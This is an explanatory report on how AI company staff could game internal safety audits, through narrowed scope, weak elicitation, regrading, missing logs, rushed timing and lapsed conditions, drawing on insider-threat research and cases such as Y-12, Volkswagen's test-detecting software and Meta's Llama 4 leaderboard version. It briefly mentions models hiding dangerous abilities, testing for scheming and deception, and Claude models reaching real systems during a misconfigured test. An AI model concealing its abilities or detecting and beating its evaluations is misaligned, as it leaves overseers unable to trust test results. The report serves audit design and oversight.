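# How staff can game internal AI safety audits, and how to prevent it

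## What an internal safety audit checks, and where staff can distort it

In an internal safety audit, an AI company checks its own work. Staff test whether a new model can do something dangerous, and colleagues then review the results and assess whether the company followed its own rules. Companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic test their models before releasing them, and the results help determine whether a launch goes ahead on time. Most of the people involved work for the company that wants to launch, and some may benefit if the audit finds no problems. Gaming an audit means trying to get a result that the facts do not support, whether by manipulating the tests, obstructing the reviewers or stalling until time runs out.

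The term "internal safety audit" covers two activities. The first is an evaluation review, in which a company checks a model's test results and safeguards before training it further, using it internally or releasing it. The second is internal audit, a term from corporate governance for a team inside the company that is independent of management, checks whether the company's controls work and reports to the board of directors. This team repeatedly examines how the company conducts its evaluation reviews, each of which covers one model at one point in time.

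Both depend on safety evaluations, which test whether a model can do, or tends to do, something dangerous, such as guiding a novice through making a biological weapon. A company's safety framework, a published policy on thresholds, tests, safeguards and who decides, sets out what the company must do after a bad result. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compared the frameworks of twelve companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the developer has said it will add safeguards or hold back a model. Nine also give conditions for stopping a release. Frameworks are no longer wholly voluntary in California, where Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish one and comply with it.

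### One release, from test plan to sign-off

A hypothetical company has finished a model and plans to launch it in five weeks. Its framework has a threshold similar to OpenAI's for biology, which a model crosses when it can meaningfully help novices create known biological or chemical threats. The company has promised that if the new model crosses this threshold, strong safeguards will be working before launch. Everyone on the project knows the safeguards aren't ready. Someone can influence the outcome at six points between the test plan and the sign-off.

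In the first week, the evaluation lead writes the test plan, which sets the audit's scope: which dangers to test for, which version of the model to test, which tests to use, and what score counts as crossing the threshold. The lead can make a clean result more likely by leaving out the test on which the previous model came closest to the threshold, testing an earlier saved copy of the model, or testing it without the web search and coding tools that customers will get. Each of these choices has an innocent justification, usually cost. Some companies have someone else review part of the work. At OpenAI, an internal safety advisory group reviews and approves the threat models, which are written accounts of how each kind of harm could happen.

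The testers then try to draw out the model's full ability to do harm, through prompts, tools, training and repeated attempts. This is called *elicitation*, and the amount of effort put into it has a large effect on the score. If the model succeeds at each dangerous task on one attempt in ten, a tester who allows a single attempt per task will report a success rate of about 10 per cent. A tester who allows ten independent attempts, and counts the task as done if any of them works, will report 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. Both numbers are accurate, but the second better reflects the risk from a patient criminal, who would keep trying. METR found a stated intention to elicit full ability in only seven of the twelve frameworks. Weak elicitation is also unusually hard to prove as gaming, because a tester can lower the score by stopping early, without saying anything false.

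Many of the model's answers are long pieces of technical advice, and in *scoring*, graders judge whether that advice would work. Suppose the company set its threshold at 50 per cent of 200 answers, and the graders pass 104, or 52 per cent. If a second review changes ten borderline passes to fails, the score drops to 47 per cent, below the threshold. Graders must also decide how to count refusals. Counting them as failures can understate the model's abilities, because the model may be able to do what it refused to do, and a determined user may find a way past the refusal.

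Reviewers don't watch the tests. They read a report, and the records behind it include prompts, transcripts, grading notes and runs that the testers abandoned. A report can be accurate in every line and still omit the highest-scoring run. If the logs are gone, or only the testing team can open them, nobody outside that team can tell that a run is missing.

*Timing* can leave reviewers too little time to check the results. If the report reaches them on a Thursday and the launch is on Monday, for example, they can object but cannot rerun a two-week test. Engineers can also keep training the model after the tests finish, so that the results apply to a version the company is not going to release.

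The committee approves the model on the condition that the safety team repairs a filter within two weeks and repeats one test within thirty days. Conditions like these lapse during *follow-up*. The team moves on to the next model, the deadlines pass, and unless somebody outside the team tracks the conditions, the approval stands as though the company had met them.

### The Three Lines Model

*Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) starts from the Three Lines Model, which most listed companies, and financial firms especially, use to divide responsibility for managing risk. The first line is the operating teams, who make the product and are responsible for managing its risks. The second line is the risk and compliance functions, which give the operating teams expert help but also monitor and challenge them. The third line is internal audit, which takes no part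 in core operations and gives the board an independent opinion on how well the company manages its risks. Outside auditors and regulators are separate from all three lines. Schuett acknowledges that the model has critics, though no alternative seems to be as fully worked out.

In the invented release, the researchers and product managers are the first line. Whether the evaluation team is a second line depends on whom it reports to. If it reports to the head of research, whose launch is waiting on the result, the company has only one line, although its organisation chart shows two. The company also has no third line, because nobody has the job of asking, some months later, why the grades of ten answers changed.

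Schuett's argument for adding an internal audit team appears in an earlier version in *AGI labs need an internal audit function* (2023), which describes a principal–agent problem. The board is responsible for overseeing risk but must rely on people with interests of their own. Many directors work part-time and depend on what senior managers tell them, and a head of research whose career would benefit from a launch may play down the dangers. Internal audit gives the board a second source of information. The chief risk officer reports how large the risk is, and the chief audit executive, who leads the audit team, reports how far to trust that figure. Schuett suggests that auditors might recalculate a risk estimate themselves, or ask an engineer to break a policy and see whether anyone notices.

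Schuett acknowledges that it is uncertain how well this would work at an AI company. In 2023 there were no studies of internal audit in an AI setting. Research in other industries associates it with stronger internal controls and better fraud prevention, but Schuett doubts that those findings match the benefits claimed for AI developers, or that they would carry over. In a survey of 51 experts from AI labs, academia and civil society, 86 per cent favoured such teams, though this measures only opinion. Audit also costs money, slows decisions, and depends on auditors who are both able and willing to find fault. The most important limitation for gaming is that senior management can capture the audit team. If the chief executive can cut its budget or redirect its work, the team adds little beyond a formal sign-off, so much depends on the detailed design of the function.

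In 2023, Schuett concluded from public documents that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia appeared to have internal audit teams, and that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not seem to. An audit team at a large listed company may spend its time on the accounts and never look at a model, so the fact that a company has one is weak evidence that it audits AI safety.

By December 2025 there was more checking, most of it aimed at models. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, list outside evaluations by METR, by Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming and deception, and by Irregular, which tests their ability to carry out cyberattacks. Developers also held ordinary corporate security certificates. But Gomez and colleagues saw "little evidence" that anyone was giving assurance about governance, organisational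 controls or compliance with safety frameworks. They relied on what companies disclose, so they could have missed an audit team that a company never mentions. Still, most of the six weak points fall in the gap they describe, because an outsider who tests a model doesn't learn whether the company's own testers stopped early, dropped a run or let a condition lapse.

Governments have started to push for this kind of assurance. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI commits its signatories to assign responsibility for it and to report the results to the board or an equivalent body, but lets them choose its form. In the United States, six companies signed an accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers: controls on models during training and deployment;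 an internal team to check that the controls work and that the company fixes the faults it finds; an independent external auditor; and an independent board committee that receives reports from the other layers. This structure resembles the Three Lines Model. The accord creates no legal duty, though Trump called it morally binding.

The six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) later got deadlines. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, they have until 31 December 2026 to form the internal team and hire the auditor, and until 31 January 2027 to put minimum internal standards in place. They also aim to hold a meeting of the board committee by the end of January. The auditors have no deadline for finishing. The wording has also loosened since September. Under the accord, the team was to check that controls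 work, which is third-line work. The December commitment is for a team "to monitor model safety", and a company could satisfy that with a second-line team that reports to the managers it monitors.

### Four explanations for the same result

Suppose that six months after the hypothetical launch, an outsider shows that the model was over the biology threshold all along. Outsiders can see only that the model is on sale without the promised safeguards and that the company said it passed review. At least four different things could have happened.

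| Explanation | What happened inside | What would tell it apart |
|---|---|---|
| Honest error | A faulty script dropped ten passes from the count | The fault would have struck good and bad news alike, and whoever found it had no reason to hide it |
| Motivated judgement | Graders rechecked the passes but not the fails, and sincerely found ten of them too generous | No one said anything they knew to be false, but close calls lean the same way again and again |
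| Deliberate manipulation by staff | Someone changed ten grades knowing that the advice would work | Signs of knowledge: messages, edited logs, reasons written afterwards |
| Override by leaders | The score stayed at 52 per cent and an executive approved the launch regardless | The test records are intact, and the decision came from someone with the power to set the rule aside |

Schuett's list of reasons why risk management fails covers the same range: poor methods, lack of time, cognitive bias, release pressure and deliberate attempts to get round a measure. These categories overlap. An executive who makes it known that 52 per cent is unwelcome may never need to override a result, because the graders will avoid producing that figure. Some overrides are legitimate. If the framework lets a named executive accept a risk, and that person does so in writing with reasons, the board can see the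 decision and judge it. An override becomes a problem when it leaves no record, or when someone later adjusts the test results to fit it.

*AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence* (Brinsa, 2026) describes evaluations that Anthropic ran with an outside partner. The prompt told Claude, Anthropic's model, that it was in a simulation with no internet access. But a misconfiguration had left the test machines online, and three Claude models got into the real systems of three organisations. The earliest incidents dated from April 2026. Anthropic found them in late July, when a competitor's disclosure led it to review its own transcripts. The false statement about internet access therefore went unnoticed for about three months through honest error. An insider who deliberately put a false statement in a test might have gone undetected for as long.

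### What is on record

A limited news search in December 2026 found no proven case of an AI company employee falsifying an internal safety audit, though it may have missed one. The safety incidents that reporters cover tend to involve models misbehaving. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reported such incidents in September, along with a new process at OpenAI for raising safety issues internally.

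The closest thing to a case is an allegation from 2024. The US State Department had commissioned a report on AI risks from Gladstone AI, whose staff spoke to more than 200 experts, including employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought, Report Says* (Perrigo, 2024), an article in TIME, reports that some lab employees privately told Gladstone that safety was lax at their companies, and worried about how management's incentives affected decisions. The Gladstone team wrote that evaluations "can be undermined and manipulated easily" by fine-tuning a model (giving it extra training) on questions known in advance. Such training could more easily teach the model to hide a dangerous ability than remove the ability. The team cited one person with "direct knowledge" of a lab who judged that the lab was doing this.

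The report names neither the person nor the lab, and the four companies did not immediately reply to TIME. One anonymous judgement shows that people close to the work thought it possible in early 2024, but not that it happened. At the time, few companies had published a safety framework and there was less to gain by cheating on one.

More recent complaints from insiders have been about haste. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for twelve OpenAI launches, left the company and explained why in an essay on 3 October 2026. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), Robinson blamed a culture in which rushing from one launch to the next leaves too little room for care. OpenAI answered that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. Robinson was in a position to know, but his complaint is about timing, in the sense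 used above, and does not allege fraud. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, is also investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies, though an investigation does not establish wrongdoing. Brinsa expects the companies' published safety statements to become evidence.

The lack of a proven case is perhaps some reassurance, but not much. Fraud comes to light when someone with access looks for it, and at the end of 2025 Gomez and colleagues found little sign that anyone was looking at this part of AI companies.

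### Evidence from other industries

Because the record is so thin, audit designers have to borrow from trades with a longer history of catching people who break the rules, such as banking, accounting and aviation. The most important similarities to AI development are that employees produce technical results under a commercial deadline and that few outsiders can check them. Gomez and colleagues cite two well-known failures. Equifax, a credit-reporting company, had risk registers and incident policies on paper in 2017 but left known vulnerabilities unpatched, which intruders then exploited. At Boeing, audits connected with the 737 MAX found that staff systematically failed to follow documented procedures. Although neither case involved staff faking a safety test, both show why an auditor who reads only the policies will miss the problem.

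The comparison is weakest on standards. An accounting firm checks a company's books against recognised rules, and a false entry breaks them. AI testers have no settled rules for how many attempts to allow a model or which tools to give it, so conduct that would count as falsification in accounting can pass as a choice of method. Lessons from fraud cases should therefore apply best to records and follow-up, since deleting a log is much the same in any industry, and least well to scope and elicitation.

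Another problem is that few specialists can audit at the level of the model, and many of them work, or used to work, on the teams they would have to audit. To avoid this conflict, banking supervisors make people wait before they audit controls they helped to design, which is practical because banks have plenty of other auditors.

Companies in most industries audit their high-risk areas about once a year, but Gomez and colleagues put the interval between major AI model releases at roughly 110 days. A developer that kept up that pace would ship three models between one annual audit and the next. A faster method, the rapid assurance review, takes six to eight weeks but gives a narrower opinion. Even then, eight weeks is about half the time between releases.

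## Working out who has the motive and the access to interfere

An audit team that gets a new model every few months cannot check everything, so it has to decide where interference is most likely. It usually does this with a threat assessment. For each decision or record that affects the audit result, the assessor asks who could change it, what that person would gain, and who would notice. The assessment covers every insider, meaning anyone with authorised access to the company's systems, records or decisions, including executives and contractors.

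Most of what researchers know about insiders comes from studies of spying, embezzlement and sabotage, and writers on AI security have started to draw on those studies. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) lists insiders among four kinds of attacker that threaten AI developers, and recommends insider-threat programmes. It focuses on people who secretly tamper with a model. Someone who wants a model to pass its audit has different motives, and may only need to stop a test early.

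### Pressure, opportunity and rationalisation

Auditors usually explain dishonesty at work with the *fraud triangle*, which goes back to the criminologist Donald Cressey's interviews with imprisoned embezzlers in the early 1950s. In Cressey's theory, fraud needs all three sides of the triangle, which *Insider Threat Study* (Cummings, Lewellen et al., 2012) describes. *Pressure* is whatever pushes a person towards fraud, typically a money problem they feel unable to tell anyone about. *Opportunity* is the ability to commit the fraud, often because controls are weak or managers aren't paying attention. *Rationalisation* is the reasoning that lets people commit fraud and still think of themselves as honest.

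American auditing standards adopted the triangle in 2002, and *Deconstructing the origins of Cressey's Fraud Triangle* (2021) counts 8,584 studies and papers that refer to it. The evidence for it is weaker than its popularity suggests, because Cressey interviewed only convicts and so could not show how many people under the same pressure stayed honest. For *Beyond the Fraud Triangle* (2015), Schuchter and Levi interviewed convicted Swiss and Austrian fraudsters and concluded that the sides can substitute for one another, though they still think fraud needs some opportunity. An assessor therefore shouldn't clear an employee merely because he has no money troubles. Cummings and colleagues also point out that opportunity is the side a company can do most about.

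Lokanan (2015), in *Challenges to the fraud triangle*, uses three cases to argue more broadly that the triangle traces fraud to one person's weak morals and neglects the social and economic setting. This is a serious gap for safety audits, because the company itself may benefit from the gaming. Schuchter and Levi distinguish people who steal from their employer from people who cheat on its behalf, and note that the second group may still profit through bonuses, promotion or keeping their jobs. Someone who games an audit to get a model through may be doing what their boss wants, and so may not need to hide it from the boss as an embezzler would.

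At an AI developer, pressure can come from *equity*, since staff often hold part of their wealth in the company's shares. Suppose an evaluation engineer has $2 million in shares and believes a failed audit would cut their value by 10 per cent. She would expect to lose $200,000 if the audit failed, so she has a motive to interfere even if nobody has offered her anything. Schuchter and Levi report that fraudsters are often driven more by fear of losing what they have than by hope of getting richer, which makes a large unsold shareholding a stronger motive than it looks. A *launch bonus* adds a deadline, so staff can lose money even when an audit result is accurate, if it arrives late.

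*Rivalry* with other companies can supply both pressure and rationalisation, because staff can tell themselves that if this launch slips, a less careful competitor will get there first. *Loyalty to a team* makes it painful to fail a model on which colleagues have spent a year, and also discourages people from reporting those colleagues. Staff may also believe that *a rule is pointless*. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) quotes a security expert's estimate that at least 30 per cent of the security rules in any large organisation are useless or worse. It observes that employees typically don't comply with rules they consider senseless, and recommends that organisations regularly look for such rules and scrap them. AI evaluation has so few settled standards that a tester who calls a threshold arbitrary may be right.

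Nearly everyone at such a company has at least one of these motives to want a clean result, so the assessor will learn more from finding out who has access than from listing who has a motive.

### What past insider cases show

The largest body of evidence comes from CERT, a security research programme at Carnegie Mellon University. Its study of insider fraud at financial companies, by Cummings and colleagues, used 67 cases since 2005 from US Secret Service files, all but one of which ended in a finding of guilt. The average fraud ran for almost 32 months before the employer detected it. Frauds by managers lasted 33 months and caused about $200,000 of damage on average, compared with 18 months and $112,000 for other staff. Managers could alter business processes and manipulate subordinates, and an AI company should expect its own senior staff to be able to do the same.

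Few of the fraudsters needed technical skill, and more than half used access that the company had given them at some point. Where the method of detection was known, audits had caught 41 per cent, and sources such as customer complaints and suspicious colleagues had caught 39 per cent. Software caught only 6 per cent because, as CERT told a committee of the US House of Representatives, malicious insiders typically do the same things on their computers as on any other day, but with a different intention. An evaluation engineer who changes a grade to cheat leaves much the same trace as one who corrects a mistake.

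These findings call for some caution because CERT's wider collection of over 3,000 incidents includes only those in which a court convicted someone or found them liable. Carnegie Mellon University's *Malicious Insiders by Motive, Collusion, Recruitment, and Disgruntlement* (2017) notes that its statistics leave out cases that were dismissed or settled out of court. The collection also leaves out cheats whom companies dealt with quietly and those nobody caught, so the true figures, especially for how long incidents last, could be higher.

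A different approach follows one person over time. *Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks* (Shaw and Sellers, 2015) describes a *critical path* that starts with personal predispositions, such as a history of breaking rules or a psychiatric condition that affects judgement. Stress at home, at work or over money then acts on these predispositions. The person begins to behave in ways that worry colleagues, and the employer responds badly, by ignoring the problem or by mishandling an investigation or dismissal. Risk accumulates at each step, but good management can take someone off the path.

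Shaw and Sellers built the model from case reports on spies, leakers, saboteurs and violent employees, along with earlier studies of such people. In one of those studies, 20 of 24 convicted American spies had difficulties with alcohol. In another, of attacks on computer systems in finance, somebody else knew something about the plan beforehand in 31 per cent of cases. Shaw and Sellers concede that the science "remains in its infancy" and that nobody has properly established how well it predicts who will do harm. The model also fits audit gaming poorly. The two most common sources of stress in CERT's wider collection of cases were dismissal and resignation, but a person who rigs an audit so that a launch can go ahead may be a contented employee with excellent reviews.

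Bunn and Sagan describe a much closer match to a gamed safety audit, at Y-12, a US nuclear weapons site in Tennessee. Wackenhut, the contractor that guarded the site, had to show in mock attacks that its guards could hold off intruders. The scores could affect the contractor's pay and possibly the guards' bonuses. Until 2003 the guards scored "outstanding", and the exercises earned $2.2 million in bonuses. In January 2004 the Department of Energy's inspector general found that the contractor had been cheating for years. Managers had told the guards, up to three weeks ahead, how many attackers would come and which buildings they would target. Managers had also swapped in their best-prepared people and kept extra armed officers on standby. Several participants said that guards had disabled the sensors in their laser-tag gear so the system could never record them as shot.

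The equivalents in an AI evaluation would be training a model on questions known in advance, sending the testers a specially prepared copy and breaking the scoring tool. Y-12 also shows that the bank cases can be misleading about collusion. Only one of the 67 frauds that Cummings and colleagues studied involved insiders working together. Bunn and Sagan cite another database in which conspiracies made up about 10 per cent of insider crimes, and complain that security planners usually prepare for a lone insider. A group gaming an audit has less reason to stay small than a group of bank thieves, because thieves have to split the proceeds with every accomplice, while a good audit result raises the value of everyone's shares at once.

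Bunn and Sagan chose cases, from banks to bodyguards, in which something had gone badly wrong, and they do not estimate how often this happens. The cases are most useful for identifying assumptions to check, such as that careful hiring solves the problem or that colleagues will report what they see. In a study of computer sabotage that they cite, supervisors or co-workers had been worried about 97 per cent of the insiders before the attack, but the organisations had ignored the signs.

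### Who can change what

The seventh edition of CERT's *Common Sense Guide to Managing Insider Risk*, by Gardner, Horneman and colleagues (2021), starts with the things worth protecting. For each one, the company records who has what kind of authorised access, how often anyone audits that access, how managers grant and revoke it, and how much harm a loss would do. The assessor then works out how each user could do damage with their permissions and knowledge. For a safety audit, the things worth protecting include the test plan, the saved copies of the model, the elicitation settings, the grades, the logs, the launch date and the list of conditions attached to an approval.

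For the hypothetical company with the biology threshold and the five-week deadline, a first attempt might look like this.

| Role | What this person can change | Who would notice | Why they might miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher who trains the model | Which saved copy goes to the testers; training on test questions; further training after the tests | An engineer who compares the tested copy with the released one | The training team labels the copies |
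| Evaluation engineer | Number of attempts, tools and prompts; grades; which runs reach the report | A second tester who works from the raw logs | Stopping early puts nothing false in the record |
| Product lead | Launch date; time and computing power for tests; follow-up on conditions | The safety committee, if it has the original schedule | A squeezed timetable looks like ordinary business |
| Executive | Budgets, appointments and committee membership; the final approval | The board, if internal audit reports to it directly | Most people who could notice work for the executive |
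| Contractor | Test questions, grades and effort spent attacking the model | Staff who regrade a sample without seeing the first grades | The company may receive only final scores |

The assessor should fill in the table from the actual permissions on the company's systems, because job titles are a poor guide to who has access. A researcher who moved off the evaluation team last year may still be able to edit its grades. Changing data deserves at least as much attention as deleting it, because modification of critical data is the most common method of sabotage in Gardner and colleagues' collection, with 135 incidents against 91 for deletion. The table should also cover access to the audit's plans. Bunn and Sagan recount that Robert Hanssen, an FBI analyst who spied for Russia, searched the bureau's database for his own name to see whether anyone was investigating him.

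The third column needs the same scrutiny as the second. Suppose the only people who see the changed grades are three other members of the evaluation team, who all have shares and are due a launch bonus. They would notice the change, but they would lose money if they spoke up. A rule that two people must sign off a change has the same weakness if both want the same result. In this company, regrading borderline answers should go at the top of the list because several people can do it, it can move the score across the threshold, and nobody without a stake in the launch would see it. An executive override can do as much harm, but only a few people can order one and it is harder to hide from the committee.

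### When the risk of discovery deters

Whether the threat of being caught will stop someone is partly a matter of arithmetic. Suppose gaming a review is worth $200,000 to the evaluation engineer, and discovery would cost her $1 million in lost pay, forfeited shares and legal fees. If she keeps the $200,000 whether or not anyone finds out, and *p* is the chance of discovery, her expected profit in dollars is

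200,000 − *p* × 1,000,000

This falls below zero when *p* is above 0.2, so the chance of detection must exceed 20 per cent to deter her. If she also loses the $200,000 when caught, the break-even point drops to 200,000 ÷ 1,200,000, or about 17 per cent.

Suppose internal audit re-examines one release in four and would spot the gaming half the time. The chance of discovery is then 12.5 per cent, which is too low to deter it. The company could raise the chance to 25 per cent by re-examining every second release. Alternatively, it could raise the cost of discovery above $1.6 million, for example by keeping shares subject to forfeiture for longer, or cut the gain below $125,000 by not paying evaluators for launches. The last option may be the cheapest because it requires no extra auditing.

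The formula overstates deterrence at most companies. The engineer acts on her own estimate of the risk, and she may not worry about an audit that she has never seen catch anyone. A penalty that arrives 32 months later, the average in the bank cases, also matters less to her than a bonus this quarter, and by then she may have sold her shares and left. If she has already gamed the audit of one release, gaming the next adds less to her potential losses, because a single investigation could expose both.

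The model doesn't work for people who think they are doing right. A grader who sincerely believes that ten borderline answers were too generous doesn't expect to be caught, because she doesn't think she has done anything wrong. Another employee may know he is breaking the rules but believe that a delay would let a reckless competitor take the lead. If preventing that is worth $1.5 million to him, the probability of detection would have to exceed 150 per cent to deter him, which is impossible. Bunn and Sagan warn that screening for loyalty misses people like this. One of their examples is Oleg Savchuk, who allegedly put a virus into the control system of the Ignalina nuclear power plant to show that it needed better security.

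The model also fails when staff cheat as a group. Suppose the chance of discovery is 24 per cent, half of it from colleagues who might speak up. If those colleagues join in, it drops to 12 per cent. Each member may also expect a lighter punishment, because a company will hesitate to dismiss a whole team. Anyone who refuses to take part damages their friendships and chances of promotion. A larger group has more people who might talk, but the cheating at Y-12 still went on for years. When the chief executive leads the group, its members may face almost no punishment if discovered unless the board or a regulator imposes it, because the person who would normally punish the cheating ordered it.

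### When dissent looks like a warning sign

Insider-threat programmes developed in response to theft, sabotage and spying, and their warning signs reflect that. Shaw and Sellers count arguments with co-workers as worrying behaviour. Their examples include the spy Jonathan Pollard, who threatened to sue his supervisor, and Benedict Arnold, the American general who defected to the British in 1780, who had written a "petulant letter to Congress". An evaluator who protests that the tests are too short, quarrels with the product lead and writes to the board would show several of the same signs, while a colleague who quietly changed ten grades would show none. Managers who wanted to get rid of the evaluator could then present the removal as a security measure.

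Even a fair-minded programme would mostly flag innocent people, because so few employees are guilty. Suppose a company has 2,000 staff, four of whom would game an audit, and a screening method that flags 90 per cent of the guilty and wrongly flags 5 per cent of everyone else. The method would flag about four guilty people and 100 innocent ones. Most real screening methods are probably less accurate than this.

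Defenders have several replies. Route Fifty's *Secret Service and CERT analyze insider threats* (2004) reported that the two organisations had found no common profile among inside attackers. Their study also warned that "an environment of mistrust" would be counterproductive. Shaw and Sellers present their model mainly as a way to assess employees who have already come to attention, and they treat a bad response by the employer as part of the danger, which suggests that a company that punishes a complaint raises its own risk. Bunn and Sagan want complaint and ombudsman processes that lead to visible action, and rewards for employees who find security weaknesses. Gardner and colleagues tell programmes to settle privacy and civil-liberty limits with the company's lawyers and to collect only the personal data they need.

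These replies show that a good programme need not punish dissent, but they depend on whoever runs it wanting to hear bad news. That is a reasonable assumption when the company is looking for a thief, but much less so when the company would profit from the misconduct, as it may when staff game a safety audit. It is safer to assess roles and permissions without scoring anyone's personality or mood, and to treat a complaint about the tests as a reason to examine them. Internal audit should hold the file, and the managers whose launch depends on the result should have no access to it.

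## Fixing the tests before anyone sees the results

Staff can often get a clean result without falsifying any numbers. They can narrow the scope, cut the testing short or test an older copy of the model, as in the hypothetical release. They can also rerun a test until they get the score they want, or change what counts as a pass.

Most of the public evidence of gaming comes from performance tests, where a company wants a high score to help sell its product. On tests for dangerous abilities, staff are tempted to aim for a low score, because a high one can delay a launch. This is harder for an auditor to detect. Raising a score usually takes work that leaves traces, such as tuning the model for the test, but staff can keep a score low without leaving traces by stopping the test early. Auditors can compare how the company ran the two kinds of test on the same model. If it gave the model ten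 tries and a full set of tools on the benchmarks in its launch announcement, but one try and no tools on the biology test, it should have to explain why.

### Scope and effort

Companies can disagree in good faith about which dangers to test for. In December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Meta's framework covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Google DeepMind's also covered harmful manipulation, automated AI research and misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend). A short list of dangers is therefore weak evidence of gaming. A better sign is a test that the company ran on its last model and dropped for this one, especially if the last model came close to the threshold.

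The main control is a dated test plan. Before the first run, the testers write down the tests, the model version, the tools, the number of attempts and runs, the scoring rules and the threshold, and give the plan to someone outside the team. They can change it later, but they record the date and reason for each change so that reviewers can see whether it came before or after the first results. The plan can be too narrow from the start, so someone with no stake in the launch has to approve it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) goes further for outside auditors and argues that they should be able to set their own metrics instead of validating the company's. An internal audit team could similarly add one test of its own choosing to every plan.

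Weak elicitation is harder to see in a plan. A model with a 30 per cent chance of solving a task in one try will solve it at least once in ten independent tries about 97 per cent of the time, because the chance of ten failures in a row is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3 per cent. The gap between one attempt and ten is even wider here than in the earlier example.

Whether one try or ten is the better measure depends on the danger. Ten is better if a patient criminal could recognise the answer that works, or could keep going after nine failures. It overstates the risk if the first failure would alert the police. The calculation also assumes that the tries are independent. A model that fails because it lacks a piece of knowledge may fail all ten times, and the tester would have to give it a search tool to find out what it could do with help.

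A score that was still rising when the tester stopped is a sign that testing ended too early. On this task the success rate is 30 per cent with one try, 51 per cent with two, 66 per cent with three and 83 per cent with five, so a tester who stops at two has not found the limit. The plan can prevent this by requiring a minimum number of attempts per task, a minimum number of hours of expert prompting, the tools that customers will get, and a copy of the model that its developers have trained not to refuse. It can also require testers to continue until further effort stops raising the score.

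Published standards are much looser than this. The seven companies whose frameworks stated an intention to draw out a model's full ability were Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42, Microsoft and Amazon, but stating an intention doesn't set how many attempts testers must make. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* also notes that xAI and Magic, which are not among the seven, relied more heavily than most on numerical benchmarks. Staff can easily keep a model's score below a set number if nobody has specified how hard they must try to raise it. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues wrote that public information rarely gives "the precise conditions under which an evaluation was conducted", so an outsider usually can't tell a weak model from a weak test.

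### Testing one version and releasing another

In April 2025 Meta released its Llama 4 models. One of them, Maverick, quickly took second place on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where visitors vote for the better of two anonymous answers, and Meta advertised the score. According to The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025), researchers then found in Meta's small print that the version on the leaderboard was an "experimental chat version" that Meta had "optimized for conversationality" and had not released to the public.

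LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, replied that Meta should have made this clearer, and it tightened its own policy, though The Verge thought Meta had not explicitly broken the rules. LMArena also published more than 2,000 of the comparisons. The Decoder (2025) reported that the model consistently gave longer and more heavily formatted answers in these, with frequent emoticons. The version the public could download did worse than several older models.

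A rumour also spread that Meta had trained Llama 4 on the test questions. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's vice-president of generative AI, said this was "simply not true". In January 2026 Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit", as The Decoder reported. He also said in the interview that the team "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results", as quoted in Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*.

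Al-Dahle and LeCun could both be right, because a team can pick a different model for each test without training any of them on the test questions. LeCun was not a neutral witness, since he was leaving to found a company and had other complaints about Meta, but Meta's own small print supports what he said about the leaderboard. He also said that Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, was "really upset" and lost confidence in those involved. If so, the team may have misled its boss as well as the public.

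In a safety test, the same trick would mean giving the testers a cautious copy and the customers a more capable one. This is easy to detect with a *fingerprint* of the model, a short string of characters that a standard program computes from the model's files. Changing a single number in the files changes the string. The company records the fingerprint when testing begins and compares it with the released model's. The fingerprint should also cover the instructions, filters and tools around the model, since these affect what a user can get it to do.

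Developers make many small changes before a launch, so the two strings will often differ for innocent reasons. The company therefore needs to decide in advance which changes require a new test. Brundage and colleagues propose that every audit finding state the conditions under which it holds and lapse automatically when those conditions are no longer met, because an accurate conclusion can become misleading "within days or weeks".

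### How Volkswagen beat a predictable test

A fingerprint would not have caught Volkswagen, because the cars in the laboratory and on the road could run identical software. The company admitted what it had done in a statement of facts attached to its plea agreement with the US Department of Justice.

In 2006 Volkswagen engineers were designing a diesel engine for the American market. Their supervisors realised that they could not meet the new US limits on nitrogen oxides, a group of pollutants, and still build a car that enough people would want, so they had the engineers write software to cheat the test. US regulators tested cars on a dynamometer, a set of rollers, using standard, published driving patterns. When the software detected one of these patterns, it switched the car to a mode that met the limits. Otherwise the car ran in a different mode and sometimes emitted 35 times the permitted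 amount.

In May 2006 an engineer warned colleagues by email that the function, which came from Audi, was "pure" test-beating and that they could not use it in that form. That autumn, other engineers raised objections with the head of engine development for the Volkswagen brand. In November he decided to go ahead and effectively told those present not to get caught. His successor approved the project again after a contentious meeting in October 2007.

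In 2012, parts started to fail in customers' cars. Engineers suspected that the cars were staying in test mode on the road, which put too much stress on the exhaust system. They explained this to two supervisors using a document that showed how the software worked, and both told them to destroy it. The engineers then made the software better at recognizing tests by having it also check the steering angle, because nobody turns the steering wheel during a test on rollers. Volkswagen installed the new version in existing cars during maintenance, and its staff told regulators and customers that the update would improve the cars.

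The scheme began to fail when outsiders ran a different test. In March 2014 Volkswagen employees learned that researchers at West Virginia University had measured emissions on the road, and that two of the three cars in the study had emitted up to about 40 times the limit. For more than a year, supervisors pretended to cooperate while staff gave regulators false explanations and offered fixes that didn't address the real cause. In August 2015 two of the supervisors approved a script for continuing the concealment at a meeting with California's regulator. At the meeting, one employee ignored the instructions and explained that some cars treated their emissions differently on the rollers.

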